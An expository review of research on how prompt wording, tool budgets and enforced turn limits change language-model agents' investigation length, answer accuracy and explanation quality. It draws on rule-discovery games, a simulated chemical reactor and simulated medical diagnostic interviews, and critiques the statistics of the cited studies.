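# How system instructions and turn limits change the turn count, accuracy and explanations of language-model agents

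## What is varied and what is measured in these experiments

A language-model agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. On each pass, the model either calls a tool, such as a web search or a command line, and reads the result, or gives its answer. Developers use agents to fix software, research questions and diagnose faults. How well an agent does depends on the model and the task, but also on how the developer phrases the instructions and how long the program lets the loop run, even though these choices look minor. Researchers have tested how these choices affect the length of an agent's investigation, the share of its answers that are right, and the quality of the reasons it gives.

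The loop is much the same across vendors. In Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, the program first sends the model the standing instructions, a description of each tool and the task. The model replies with text, a request for one or more tool calls, or both. The program runs the requested tools and adds the results to the conversation, and the model replies again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call, and that reply is the answer.

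### An invented run

Suppose a developer builds an agent with this system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any task: "Answer questions about local history. Be thorough. Give the year and your reason." The program running the model allows at most six turns, and the model is not told about this turn limit. A user asks when the (fictional) Marle Bridge opened.

A turn is one model output and any tool result that follows it. In the first turn, the agent searches an encyclopedia and finds that work on the bridge started in 1930 and took two years. In the second, it searches a newspaper archive to check this and finds a report of the opening ceremony from May 1932. In the third, it calls no tool and writes that the bridge opened in 1932, because work started in 1930 and took two years and a newspaper covered the opening in May 1932. The year is the final answer,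 and the reasons given for it are the justification. One complete attempt is a run, and the full record of its messages, tool calls, results and answer is the trajectory.

The agent used three of its six turns. Anthropic would also count three, one for each pass that includes tool calls and one for the closing text. But in OpenAI's guide *Running agents*, a whole run is one "application-level turn", so the bridge question took a single turn. Turns also differ from tool calls. If the agent had sent both searches at once, it would have made the same two calls but finished in two turns. Turn counts from different studies are comparable only if the studies define a turn the same way.

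### Instructions about effort, stated numbers and enforced limits

"Be thorough" is an instruction about effort that contains no number, and its effect depends on the model. In its advice on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting best practices* warns that lines such as "If in doubt, use [tool]" cause too many tool calls. Developers had added these lines because earlier models called tools too rarely.

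A developer can also put a number in the prompt, such as "make ten calls". OpenAI's coding cheatsheet for GPT-5 similarly recommends giving the model a tool budget and specifying when it should be more or less thorough. The prompt doesn't enforce the number, so an agent may stop after four calls or continue to fourteen.

In the experiments in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), models by default called tools even when they didn't need them. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Prompts that discouraged tool use reduced the number of calls, but they also did so on hard tasks where the model needed the tool, and accuracy fell most on those tasks. Users could not reliably get the best accuracy for a given number of calls by changing the prompt.

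An enforced limit is set in the program and stops the loop regardless of the prompt. In Anthropic's toolkit the setting is `max_turns`, and the final text-only reply counts towards it. If the developer sets it to two, the Marle Bridge run ends after the archive search with an error and no answer, even though the agent has already found everything it needs. An evaluator who marks missing answers as wrong will record lower accuracy.

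*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) gives each run a budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. When the budget runs out, the program adds an answer line and takes whatever the model writes there as its answer. Accuracy measured this way will differ from accuracy measured by a program that treats an exhausted budget as a missing answer.

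These controls are easy to mix up because developers often change them together. If a developer tells an agent "you have six turns" and also enforces a six-turn limit, either the statement or the limit could cause a change in behaviour. Anthropic also offers a separate effort setting, which alters how much the model reasons within each response. An experimenter studying wording or turn limits has to hold this setting fixed.

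### Turns, accuracy and four kinds of good reason

Turns used is the number of turns an agent takes before it answers or the program stops it. Some studies instead record call frequency, which is the share of runs in which the agent calls a tool at least once. Accuracy is the share of runs whose final answer matches a reference answer.

Justification quality is harder to measure, and accuracy is a poor proxy for it. Suppose the agent had answered "1932", explaining that work began in 1929 and took three years, while the encyclopedia entry gives 1930 and two years. Both give 1932, so an evaluator who compares only the year with the reference will mark the run as correct, even though the explanation contradicts the agent's own evidence.

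A justification can be good in at least four senses. Two of them are being factually correct and being supported. A justification is factually correct if its claims are true, and supported if the agent's observations back up those claims and its steps lead to the answer. Suppose the agent skips the archive search but still writes that a newspaper covered the opening in May 1932. If such an article exists, the claim is true but unsupported, because the agent never saw the article. If the encyclopedia is wrong and the agent repeats it accurately, the claim is supported but false.

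A third sense is faithfulness, the degree to which a justification reports what produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, and warns against conflating them. An explanation can also be supported without being faithful. For example, a model might have learned the year 1932 in training and would have given it whatever the encyclopedia said. If it then cites the encyclopedia entry, the entry supports the answer but did not influence it.

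Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in systems that retrieve documents and cite them. A grader can check support by comparing the claims with the tool results. Checking faithfulness usually requires an intervention, such as altering the encyclopedia entry and seeing whether the answer changes.

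The last sense is persuasiveness, and people notice some reasoning errors much more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants one model-written moral judgement about an image, with reasoning that was either clean or contained a planted error. Participants reported an error in 69% of the cases with a contradiction, 39% of those with a missing step and 15.5% of the clean cases. A confident tone made them less likely to spot errors but left their agreement and trust roughly unchanged. Moral judgements about images are quite different from what most agents do. Still, an agent that skips a check also leaves a step missing, so people who grade its reasons by reading them may overlook the omission.

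*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) concludes more harshly that explanations persuade people without informing them. Participants judged a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. They accepted 57% of the answers when they saw no explanation and 66% when they also read an argument for the answer. The evidence does not fully support the conclusion, because each condition had only 25 people and most of the increase came from correct answers, where acceptance rose from 61% to 75%.

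### Prompt sensitivity and how much of it is real

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) defines prompt sensitivity as how strongly a model's output depends on the exact wording of its prompt. In an experiment, it is how much a measured result changes between equivalent wordings, meaning wordings that ask for the same thing.

The early work dealt with models that answered in one go, without tools. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, left the words alone and changed only the formatting: capitals, spacing, the punctuation after a label, the numbering of options. For each task they took a sample of equivalent formats and computed the gap between the best and the worst,

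$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D),$$

where $m(p_i, D)$ is the model's accuracy on dataset $D$ under format $p_i$. With LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76 percentage points. That was the extreme. The median was 7.5 points across 53 tasks, with ten formats for each.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions themselves, testing 20 models on 39 tasks. On one task, T0pp ranked first under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" cut the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. These models are several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

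The studies also differ in how they scored answers. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities the model assigned to the permitted answers and took the highest, rather than reading what the model wrote. Mizrahi and colleagues used exact string matching on their BIG-bench tasks, so a right answer in unexpected words counted as wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that methods like these create much of the sensitivity they appear to measure.

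To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They used a rigid scoring method where one existed, and also scored every benchmark with an LLM judge, a second language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under the rigid method. The standard deviation was 0.28 under that method and 0.005 under the judge.

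They also asked whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means the same order every time. The last column comes from a check in which people graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
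|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The first three rows compare the same four open models under both methods, and the MATH row covers all seven models. The rigid scorer for MATH recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and the rankings on that benchmark were stable without a judge. On ARC-Challenge, better scoring removes nearly all the instability.

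The objection does not explain every result. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation is still only 0.50 with the judge, and at least one template changed whether the answer was right for 48% of the questions in the human check. Hua and colleagues read the human check as evidence that templates have minimal impact, which is hard to reconcile with the 48% figure. A small model probably guesses on many GPQA questions, and guesses change easily. These changes partly cancel out in an average, so accuracy can stay steady even when the answer to a given question depends on its phrasing.

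Liu and Chu found that equivalent prompts led to different probabilities for the correct next token in open models of at most four billion parameters. Their measurement did not involve answer extraction. This only partly answers the objection, because a model's probabilities can change while its written answer stays the same.

Similar scoring errors occur with agents. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compares the conclusion an agent states in its reasoning with the action it then takes. When a program searched the free text for the conclusion, the two appeared to disagree in 26.4% of cases for one model and 22.0% for another. When the agent had to put its decision in a tag, the rates dropped to 0.7% and 1.8%. The search had often picked up an option the model mentioned only in passing.

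### Wording can change the evidence

Hua and colleagues tested no agents, and their objection does not cover the way wording can affect an agent's use of tools. A model without tools has the same information under every equivalent wording, whereas an agent has to look up its information, and the wording can affect whether it does. Without "Be thorough", the agent in the bridge example might skip the newspaper archive. The run would then be a turn shorter, and the justification would rest on the encyclopedia alone. If the encyclopedia is wrong, the answer will be wrong too, and more lenient scoring will not correct it.

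Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked the model Qwen3-8B how many heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) a molecule has. They gave it four options and a tool that counts heavy atoms. The model called the tool and answered correctly under four of five equivalent wordings. The other wording showed the molecule before the question, and the model started counting atoms in prose, used up its token budget without calling the tool, and chose the wrong option. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the tool's output in the prompt, so the model didn't need to call it, the model answered correctly under all five wordings.

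## A hidden-rule game in which the prompt sets the number of experiments

In some tasks an agent can't look up the answer and must find it by experiment. *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing* (Werbrouck, Lindsay and colleagues, 2025) adapts a children's parlour game into such a task. An agent visits an alien market that sells almost everything, and has to work out what the aliens refuse to sell. Its one tool takes a word and returns whether the item is for sale. The hidden rule is that the aliens sell nothing with an m or a p in its name, so they sell bread but not milk or soup. The researchers made up the rule, so an agent can't remember it from training.

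The researchers used two prompts. The open prompt lets the agent stop at any point, and they ran each of five models five times with it. The fixed-number prompt requires the agent to make exactly n calls before it answers. They tested 14 values of n from 5 to 90, with three runs at each value.

An answer earned one point for each correct letter and lost half a point for each extra rule, so the highest score was 2. "No p, m or l" would earn 1.5, and "no p or l" would earn 0.5. The researchers first used an LLM judge, but some of its scores were unreliable, so they graded the answers by hand.

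With the open prompt, GPT-5 clearly did best, but it made many more calls than the others. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash typically made some observations, proposed a rule that fitted them and scored poorly. Scores improved markedly with the fixed-number prompt. Werbrouck and colleagues conclude that the other models "simply stopped their investigation too soon", and that GPT-5's lead is therefore not a sign of better reasoning.

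### Stopping too soon as an explanation

The rise in scores fits this explanation, but some of it could come from other differences in the prompts' wording. The open prompt ends with "Make sure you verify your responses." The fixed-number prompt replaces this line with instructions to keep refining the hypothesis, to think along the way and to admit not knowing the answer if that is the case. An agent told to verify may look for more words that fit its rule, whereas the instruction to refine implies that the rule still needs work.

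*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) gives some reason to suspect this. Karim and Keon gave five models a fixed budget of noisy measurements to use on new candidates or on re-testing promising ones. Three models used most of the budget for re-testing, and they re-tested less when they received a list of untried candidates. But they did not vary the word "verify" in the experiment. Re-testing is also more useful with noisy measurements than in the alien market, where the same word always gets the same reply.

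Comparing only the fixed-number runs is a cleaner test, since they differ only in n. If scores rise with n, the number of calls matters. To find the effect of the wording, the researchers would have to compare the two prompts at equal numbers of calls. If an agent stops after eight calls under the open prompt, its score should be compared with the scores for n = 8. Three runs per value are too few for this, because a single run that scores 2 instead of 0 raises their average by 0.67, a third of the whole scale.

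In at least one run, the agent failed even though it had enough evidence. GPT-5 mini found the rule about p but missed the one about m. It listed "camera, tomato, cucumber, human, potato, pear, grape" as refused words with no p. The first four all contain an m, which pointed to the missing rule, and the last three do contain a p. More calls would probably not have fixed this. Werbrouck and colleagues point out that models often have trouble telling which letters a word contains because they read tokens, not letters.

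The paper's conclusion about GPT-5 is also too strong. Reasoning about an unknown rule includes deciding how much evidence is enough, and GPT-5 made that decision better than the other models when the prompt left it to them.

### How many tries a rule needs

The number of calls an agent needs depends on how often it will see a refusal. Werbrouck and colleagues found that 32.48% of the words in a list of 10,000 English words contain an m or a p. Only 1.29% contain a z. If an agent picks words at random and the aliens refuse a share $q$ of them, the chance that it sees no refusal in $k$ tries is

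$$P(\text{no refusal}) = (1-q)^k.$$

Under the real rule, the chance of no refusal in five tries is $0.6752^5 \approx 0.14$. If the aliens refused only words with a z, that chance in twenty tries would be $0.9871^{20} \approx 0.77$.

| Letters the aliens refuse | Chance of no refusal in 5 tries | In 20 tries | In 90 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| m or p | 14% | 0.04% | nearly 0% |
| z | 94% | 77% | 31% |

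With the z rule, an agent that stopped after twenty calls would usually have no evidence to work from, and even ninety calls would often not be enough. The same problem occurs in the Eleusis benchmark, hosted by Hugging Face, where models have to discover hidden rules about playing cards. Models found "only aces" harder than the more complex rule "only even ranks" because aces are rare, so the models needed more evidence to confirm the rule.

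With the real market rule, however, five random words would include a refusal 86% of the time, so a lack of refusals is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores. The agent also can't tell from a refusal which letter caused it, and has to choose more words to find out.

Agents also don't choose words at random. Many began with "apple", which the aliens refuse. The refusal was misleading because "apple" has a double p. Some of these agents decided that the aliens refuse any word with a double p, tested this rule and took it as confirmed.

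Suppose, for example, that the agent tries "pepper" and "slipper" next. The aliens refuse both, as the double-p rule predicts. "Pear" would be a much better test, because the double-p rule wrongly implies that the aliens sell pears.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) explains, drawing on earlier work in psychology, that only a negative test can show that a hypothesis is too narrow. A positive test is an example that fits the current hypothesis, and a negative test is one that doesn't. Every word with a double p also contains a p, so if the hypothesis is "contains a double p" and the true rule is "contains a p", every positive test comes out as expected. An agent could try ninety double-p words and still give the wrong answer.

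Since so much depends on the first word, several short runs may do better than one long one. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports consistent gains when language models split a fixed budget of queries between parallel attempts, even though it proves that on its tasks splitting the budget can't beat the best possible strategy for a single attempt. The models' single attempts must have been well short of that strategy, and the paper found that the models often settled early on a poor solution that was easy to find.

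### A simulated reactor where more time did not help

Werbrouck and colleagues ran a second experiment with a simulated chemical reactor. Chip makers coat surfaces in such reactors by releasing two gases in turn. Each gas reacts with the surface until no free sites remain, so every cycle adds the same thin layer. The agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, controlled valves and temperatures and could see only the pressure and the weight of the deposited material. In the prompt, the researchers specified how much reactor time the agent had and told it to describe how the system behaves.

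In an easy version, half a second of gas was enough to fill the surface. All three runs discovered the self-limiting reaction within the 3,600 seconds allowed. In a harder version, one reaction was slower and one chemical, B, evaporated much less readily. To see the full reaction, the agent had to heat B from 300 to 550 kelvin and release it for at least 40 seconds. With 3,600 seconds, every run described only a process with very little growth. The researchers doubled the time to 7,200 seconds, but every run still described only that process.

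They then kept the longer time and also stated in the prompt that a single layer of material typically weighs between 10 and 50 nanograms per square centimetre. One run still got stuck. In another, the agent got faster growth only because it had heated the reactor so much that B decomposed, and it mistook this for the layer-by-layer process. In the third, the agent discovered that the reaction was slow and achieved full layers.

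One success in three runs could be luck, but the reference value could plausibly have helped. An agent that sees a little growth and doesn't know what a full layer weighs has no sign that anything is missing, and can spend any amount of extra time measuring the same weak process. With the reference value, it can see that the growth is too small. The wording may also have hinted at the answer, since Werbrouck and colleagues suspect that the word "monolayer" steered agents towards describing their observations as the known industrial technique.

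In early trials, agents also consistently used much less reactor time than the prompt gave them, and none of the prompts the researchers tried made them use all of it. Eventually, a simple program kept telling the agent to continue until it had used 90% of the time. The researchers used this kind of nudging in a larger version with four chemicals, where three runs explored three different parts of the system. In one run, the agent never recognised that chemical A could etch the surface, and used it as a "cleaning agent" between experiments.

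Search agents behave similarly. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), agents often stopped early on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, despite a generous quota of tool calls. When the researchers pushed GLM-4.5 to continue once, its tool use more than doubled and its accuracy rose from 19% to 27%, so it had stopped too soon on some questions. But most of its answers were still wrong, and the gains shrank as the number of calls in a run grew.

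### Rule discovery when agents cannot stop early

*Numberwang*, a pilot study from January 2025, tested whether eleven models could each find ten rules about lists of whole numbers, such as "the numbers must increase". For each rule, a model saw three lists that followed it. The model could then propose five lists per round for up to 19 rounds, and was told which ones followed the rule. The prompt instructed it to try to falsify its hypotheses and to avoid confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes.

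On average, the models found 11% of the rules. Four models found none, and the best, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, found four of the ten. In about a quarter of the games, the model didn't use the required output format. The main cause of the other failures was confirmation bias, despite the advice. When evidence contradicted their rule, some models added special cases to it instead of dropping it. The models are now old, and each played each rule only once. A model could also stop as soon as it was confident, so the scores don't show whether it failed because it stopped early or because it tested poorly.

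Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, removed early stopping by giving every model exactly 45 turns. In each turn the model guessed a rule about three numbers and then tested a new set of three. It succeeded if any of its guesses was right. Success still ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B, run without step-by-step reasoning, to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a model succeeded, it needed fewer than 12 turns on average. Failed games ran for all 45, so the low scores must come from how the models tested and reasoned rather than from a lack of turns.

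Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two prompts based on methods psychologists developed for people. With one, the model must make its next test the opposite of the last in some respect. With the other, it must state two rules, one for the sets that fit and one for the sets that don't. The paper reports that such prompts raised success from 42% to 56% on average, but these figures match only the six models that reasoned at length before replying. For the five that didn't, the opposites prompt raised average success from 19% to 25%, while the two-rule prompt lowered it to 13%.

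Bertolazzi and colleagues gave 12 models up to 20 turns to identify a hidden category, such as "animals", from examples that suggested a narrower one, such as "vertebrates". A wrong guess did not end the game. The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, succeeded in 75% of games. Only 27% of its tests were positive, compared with 66–82% for the models that didn't reason before replying. Positive testing still predicted failure in an analysis that allowed for differences between models, which was needed because a stronger model might both test better and succeed for other reasons.

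More turns help with some kinds of rule more than others. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) raised the number of exploration turns from 10 to 20 for 19 models. Average accuracy rose by more than 10% in three types of task, including circuits and puzzles, and hardly at all in three others, including ciphers. The extra turns may not account for all of the improvement, because the researchers also gave the models two attempts at each answer instead of one.

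### Finding the rule and knowing when to stop

The Eleusis benchmark directly measures when a model stops experimenting. On each of up to 30 turns, the model plays a card and writes down its best current rule, whether or not it submits that rule as a guess. Hugging Face can therefore compare the turn on which a model first wrote down the right rule with the turn on which it submitted it. The alien-market scores don't allow this comparison because they depend only on the final answer.

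GPT-5.2 Pro eventually solved 97% of its games, but it waited an average of 4.6 turns after finding the right rule. Most of the other models lost more points by guessing too early, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 made especially many wrong guesses. An instruction to make more calls might help those two models but would only slow GPT-5.2 Pro down. The benchmark used a single prompt, so it can't show whether different wording would change either behavior.

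Some agents would be more accurate if they stopped sooner. At selected points in the runs of three small models, *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) compared the accuracy of answering immediately with that of making more tool calls. Qwen2.5-7B was right 17.1% of the time when it answered immediately and 6.5% when it continued. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 15.9% and 0.5%.

### What current models do with their experiments

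Recent models can discover quite complicated rules. In *ExplorationBench*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) gave ten systems a small programming language with a manual that is wrong in many places. For example, a command to print 100 prints 127. Each system could make up to 48 tool calls to find out how the language really works, and then had to write programs for 70 new tasks. The best run of Claude Opus 5 scored 89.0%, and the best run of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.1%. Before exploring, no run of any system scored above 15.7%.

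Two runs of the same system, Kimi K3, ended at 5.7% and 79.0%. Early stopping can't explain such differences, because every run used at least 45 of its 48 calls. Both the choice of tests and the act of choosing them seem to matter. When the systems had to repeat the tests from their own best run, the median score fell from 67.4% to 41.2%, although the evidence was identical. Part of this drop may be because Zhang and colleagues compared the best of three free runs with a single repeat. But Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, had found the same pattern with GPT-4o, which learned less from reading test results than from choosing the tests itself.

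Strong models still sometimes stop exploring too soon. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes an agent running on Claude Opus 5 in a game about combining gems. After one failed combination, the agent wrote "never combine tier-3 gems". It then treated its list of recipes as complete and repeated the same plan. This is one case, and the paper does not estimate how often this happens.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) varied both the budget and the instructions. Its agents had to find out which variables in a simulated system directly cause an outcome. The reliable experimental method is a controlled experiment, which changes one variable while holding the others fixed. In the simpler version of the task, where all effects were linear, a budget 125 times larger raised the share of fully correct answers from 17% to 78%. But the agent ran controlled experiments only at the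 largest budget, and only in 15% of attempts. It mostly used the extra budget to test more variables. In a version with nonlinear effects, larger budgets did lead to more controlled experiments, and the median rose from 4 to 14.

Liu and colleagues tested wording most directly in the nonlinear version, where they varied only the instructions added to the prompt. A fuller statement of the goal, with advice on when to stop, raised the median number of controlled experiments only from 4 to 5 and did not improve the agents' estimates of the effects. A five-step procedure that included holding the other variables fixed raised the median to 9 and reduced the median error from 0.102 to 0.078. In the alien market, a comparable instruction would be to try words that the aliens should sell under the current rule, which is much more specific than "Keep refining your hypothesis."

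However, a procedure did not make weaker models as good as stronger ones. In the linear version, three models that had never run a controlled experiment ran 2.7 to 4.5 per attempt when given written steps to follow. They found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 100% without the steps.

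## Diagnostic interviews under different turn limits

Several research groups have tested the effect of a higher turn limit in simulated medical consultations, where an agent also has to gather its own evidence. The agent under test is a language model that plays the doctor. Another language model plays the patient and answers from a case file that the doctor can't see. The doctor asks questions, orders tests and names a diagnosis, which an LLM judge usually compares with the correct one.

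In one case, a 45-year-old man reports chest pain and shortness of breath that started while he was walking his dog. One blood test makes a heart attack less likely, another suggests a blood clot, and a chest scan shows a clot in his lung. An agent that reaches its turn limit before it orders the scan has to guess or give no answer.

### AgentClinic and the peak at twenty turns

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for diagnostic interviews, tested the turn limit on cases adapted from the US medical licensing exam, with GPT-4 as the doctor. With a limit of 20, the doctor and the patient could each speak 20 times.

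| Turn limit | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 25% | 38% | 52% | 48% | 43% |

The rise up to 20 turns is far too large to be chance, but the fall after that is less certain. If the researchers ran all 215 of their exam cases at each limit, the standard error of the difference between 52% and 43% is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{215} + \frac{0.43 \times 0.57}{215}} \approx 0.048,$$

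or 4.8 percentage points. The gap of nine points is a little less than twice that, so it could still be chance.

Schmidgall and colleagues suggest different causes for the lower accuracy at short and long limits. At short limits, the agent sometimes gave no diagnosis, perhaps because it didn't have enough information. They don't report how often this happened, so it is unclear how much of the drop to 25% it explains. At long limits, the model has to process a longer dialogue, which can be difficult for language models. They did not test whether this lowered accuracy.

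In the journal version of the paper, Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) also read a sample of GPT-4's dialogues and worked out what share of the relevant facts the doctor agent had obtained. The average was 72% when the diagnosis was correct and 63% when it was wrong. This fits the idea that agents do badly at short limits because they gather too little information. But the gap is small, and the comparison didn't vary the turn limit. Some cases may be easier both to ask about and to diagnose.

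### What the program does at the limit

As with token budgets, accuracy depends on whether the program asks for an answer when the turns run out. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) counts any consultation that goes beyond 50 turns as a failure, while *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks for a diagnosis at the limit. The choice matters most at short limits, because more runs reach them. Part of the steep rise in AgentClinic's accuracy between 10 and 20 turns could therefore come from how the program handles unfinished runs and not from better-informed diagnoses.

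Agents that are required to give a diagnosis don't always give a useful one. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) required a one-line diagnosis at the end of every consultation. Among 943 wrong consultations by three older models, the agent never produced a usable diagnosis in 9%. In 40%, it hedged or recommended further tests even though it already had enough evidence, and in 30% it never asked the few questions that the reviewers considered decisive. Extra turns could help with this last group, but only if the agent used them to ask those questions.

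### Why more questions often don't help

Mohamed and colleagues tested 15 models on 1,387 cases. When they varied the maximum length of the consultation, accuracy typically levelled off after 6 to 12 turns. The agents' questions became more relevant with more turns, but their diagnoses barely improved. Only one model, HuatuoGPT, clearly benefited from a longer limit.

With a limit of 20 turns, the agents stopped early in 45% to nearly 100% of consultations, depending on the model. Raising the limit further can't help a model much if it rarely uses all 20 turns.

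However, a short interview can still be a good one. On 60 difficult cases, three resident physicians using the same simulated patient were right 48% of the time after an average of 7.3 turns, compared with 27% after 12.3 turns for five models. The models tended to ask general screening questions, while the physicians asked more targeted ones, such as whether the patient gets breathless when lying flat, which is a sign of heart failure.

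An agent can stop before it reaches a limit, so fixing the number of questions is a better test of longer interviews. In *Improving Interactive Diagnostic Ability of a Large Language Model Agent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) had agents give a ranked list of likely diseases after either 10 or 20 questions. They used 2,500 cases from each of two sets of hospital records, one Chinese and one American. On the Chinese records, their own system ranked the correct disease first in 50% of cases after 10 questions and 51% after 20. On the American records, it did so in 31% and 32%. Even with this many cases, one-point differences could be due to chance. Many of the other models got worse with more questions.

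Sun and colleagues suggest that models make more things up in long conversations, but they didn't test this. The explanation for AgentClinic's decline is similar and was also untested. *MedKGEval* (2025) appears to support the idea, because diagnoses were less accurate in longer dialogues. But the researchers grouped the dialogues by their final length, and harder cases probably need more questions, so the lower accuracy could be due to difficulty rather than length. A direct test would add irrelevant exchanges to a dialogue while leaving the medical evidence unchanged.

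Another experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that the main problem is knowing what to look for. They gave DeepSeek R1 a list of ten possible diseases, including the right one, before it interviewed the patient. On the American records, it found the right disease in 43% of cases, compared with 38% when it read the complete record without a list. This comparison favors the interviews because guessing from a list of ten is much easier. Still, the agent could evidently conduct a useful interview when it had specific diseases to tell apart.

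### KlinikeBench scores the whole consultation

An agent can also reach the right diagnosis without a proper examination. To measure this, Fang and colleagues worked with about 35 clinicians, who wrote 333 tasks. Each task has a simulated patient, a set of clinical tools and a hidden list of requirements. The agent has 32 turns, counting both questions to the patient and tool calls, and can speak to the patient at most ten times.

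The benchmark scores four components of each consultation. For task $i$:

- $D_i$ is 1 if the final diagnosis matches the reference or an accepted alternative, and 0 otherwise.
- $W_i$ is 1 if the agent used every required tool, and 0 otherwise.
- $A_i$ is 1 if the details of its tool calls meet the task's constraints, and 0 otherwise.
- $H_i$ is the fraction of required topics that the agent asked about. A topic doesn't count if the patient brings it up without being asked.

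Strict success requires all four:

$$s_i = D_i \, W_i \, A_i \, \mathbf{1}[H_i = 1], \qquad \text{strict success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[H_i = 1]$ equals 1 if the agent asked about every required topic and 0 if it missed any. Since the formula multiplies the terms, a single failure makes the task score 0. If an agent does everything else right but asks about only three of four topics, $H_i = 0.75$ and $s_i = 0$.

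Fang and colleagues tested 31 models. Claude Opus 5 had the highest strict success rate, at 29.4%, although it gave the correct diagnosis in 90.7% of tasks. Its questions covered 89.9% of the required topics on average, but it used all the required tools in only 44.1% of tasks. It therefore failed to use at least one required tool in about four-fifths of its failures. The gap was even larger for GPT-5.3-Codex, which gave the correct diagnosis in 84.4% of tasks but had a strict success rate of 3.6%.

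Strict success partly measures how closely the agent's choices match those of the clinician who wrote the task, so these figures don't mean that most of the correct diagnoses were lucky guesses. The agent can't see the list of required tools, and a competent doctor might reasonably skip a test that the clinician included. The program also checks only that the agent called each tool, not whether the result was useful, and some tools return default values or no result.

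The four components score how the agent conducts the investigation. The agent also records its reasoning and confidence with each diagnosis, but no component grades either. In one case of a dangerous heart rhythm, GPT-6 Astra and a small trained model, Qwen3-4B, both passed the checks. GPT-6 Astra asked focused questions and recorded a specific diagnosis. Qwen3-4B wrote garbled statements late in the consultation and recorded a broad diagnosis with high confidence when it reached the limit.

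The effect of the interactive format also varies widely between models. Fang and colleagues compared it with a version in which the model reads a full intake summary and gives its diagnosis immediately. GPT-5.4 was 12.9 percentage points more accurate in the interactive version, perhaps because it could order tests as well as ask questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell from 63.9% with the full summary to 29.4% in the interactive version.

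### Raising KlinikeBench's step cap

Fang and colleagues ran 50 of the tasks with higher turn limits and with no limit to see whether 32 turns were too few. They discuss GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in the main text and report two more models in the appendix. The table gives strict success.

| Model | Default cap (32) | Cap of 45 | Cap of 60 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 34% | 32% | 36% |
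| Claude Opus 5 | 34% | 36% | 40% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20% | 26% | 22% | 26% |
| Grok 4.7 | 22% | 50% | 38% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 22% | 14% | 20% |

Most of the scores are higher than with the default cap, but they don't rise steadily. GPT-6 Astra's rise from 28% to 36% means it got four more of the 50 tasks right, 18 instead of 14, with only one run per task. The 95% confidence interval for this change runs from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 20. For Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, every interval also includes zero, so the uneven pattern may be noise.

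The comparisons also aren't independent, because each model's other three scores are all compared with a single default run. If that run happened to go badly, all three would look like improvements.

A separate set of runs in the same paper gives an idea of how large the noise is. These runs used the same patient model and judge on what appear to be the same 50 tasks, but Claude Opus 5 scored 24%, compared with 34% in the table, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 8% instead of 20%. These differences are larger than any change the two models showed when the cap was raised. Some of the noise comes from the judge. When it rescored the same transcripts, Grok 4.7's result changed from 20% to 24%.

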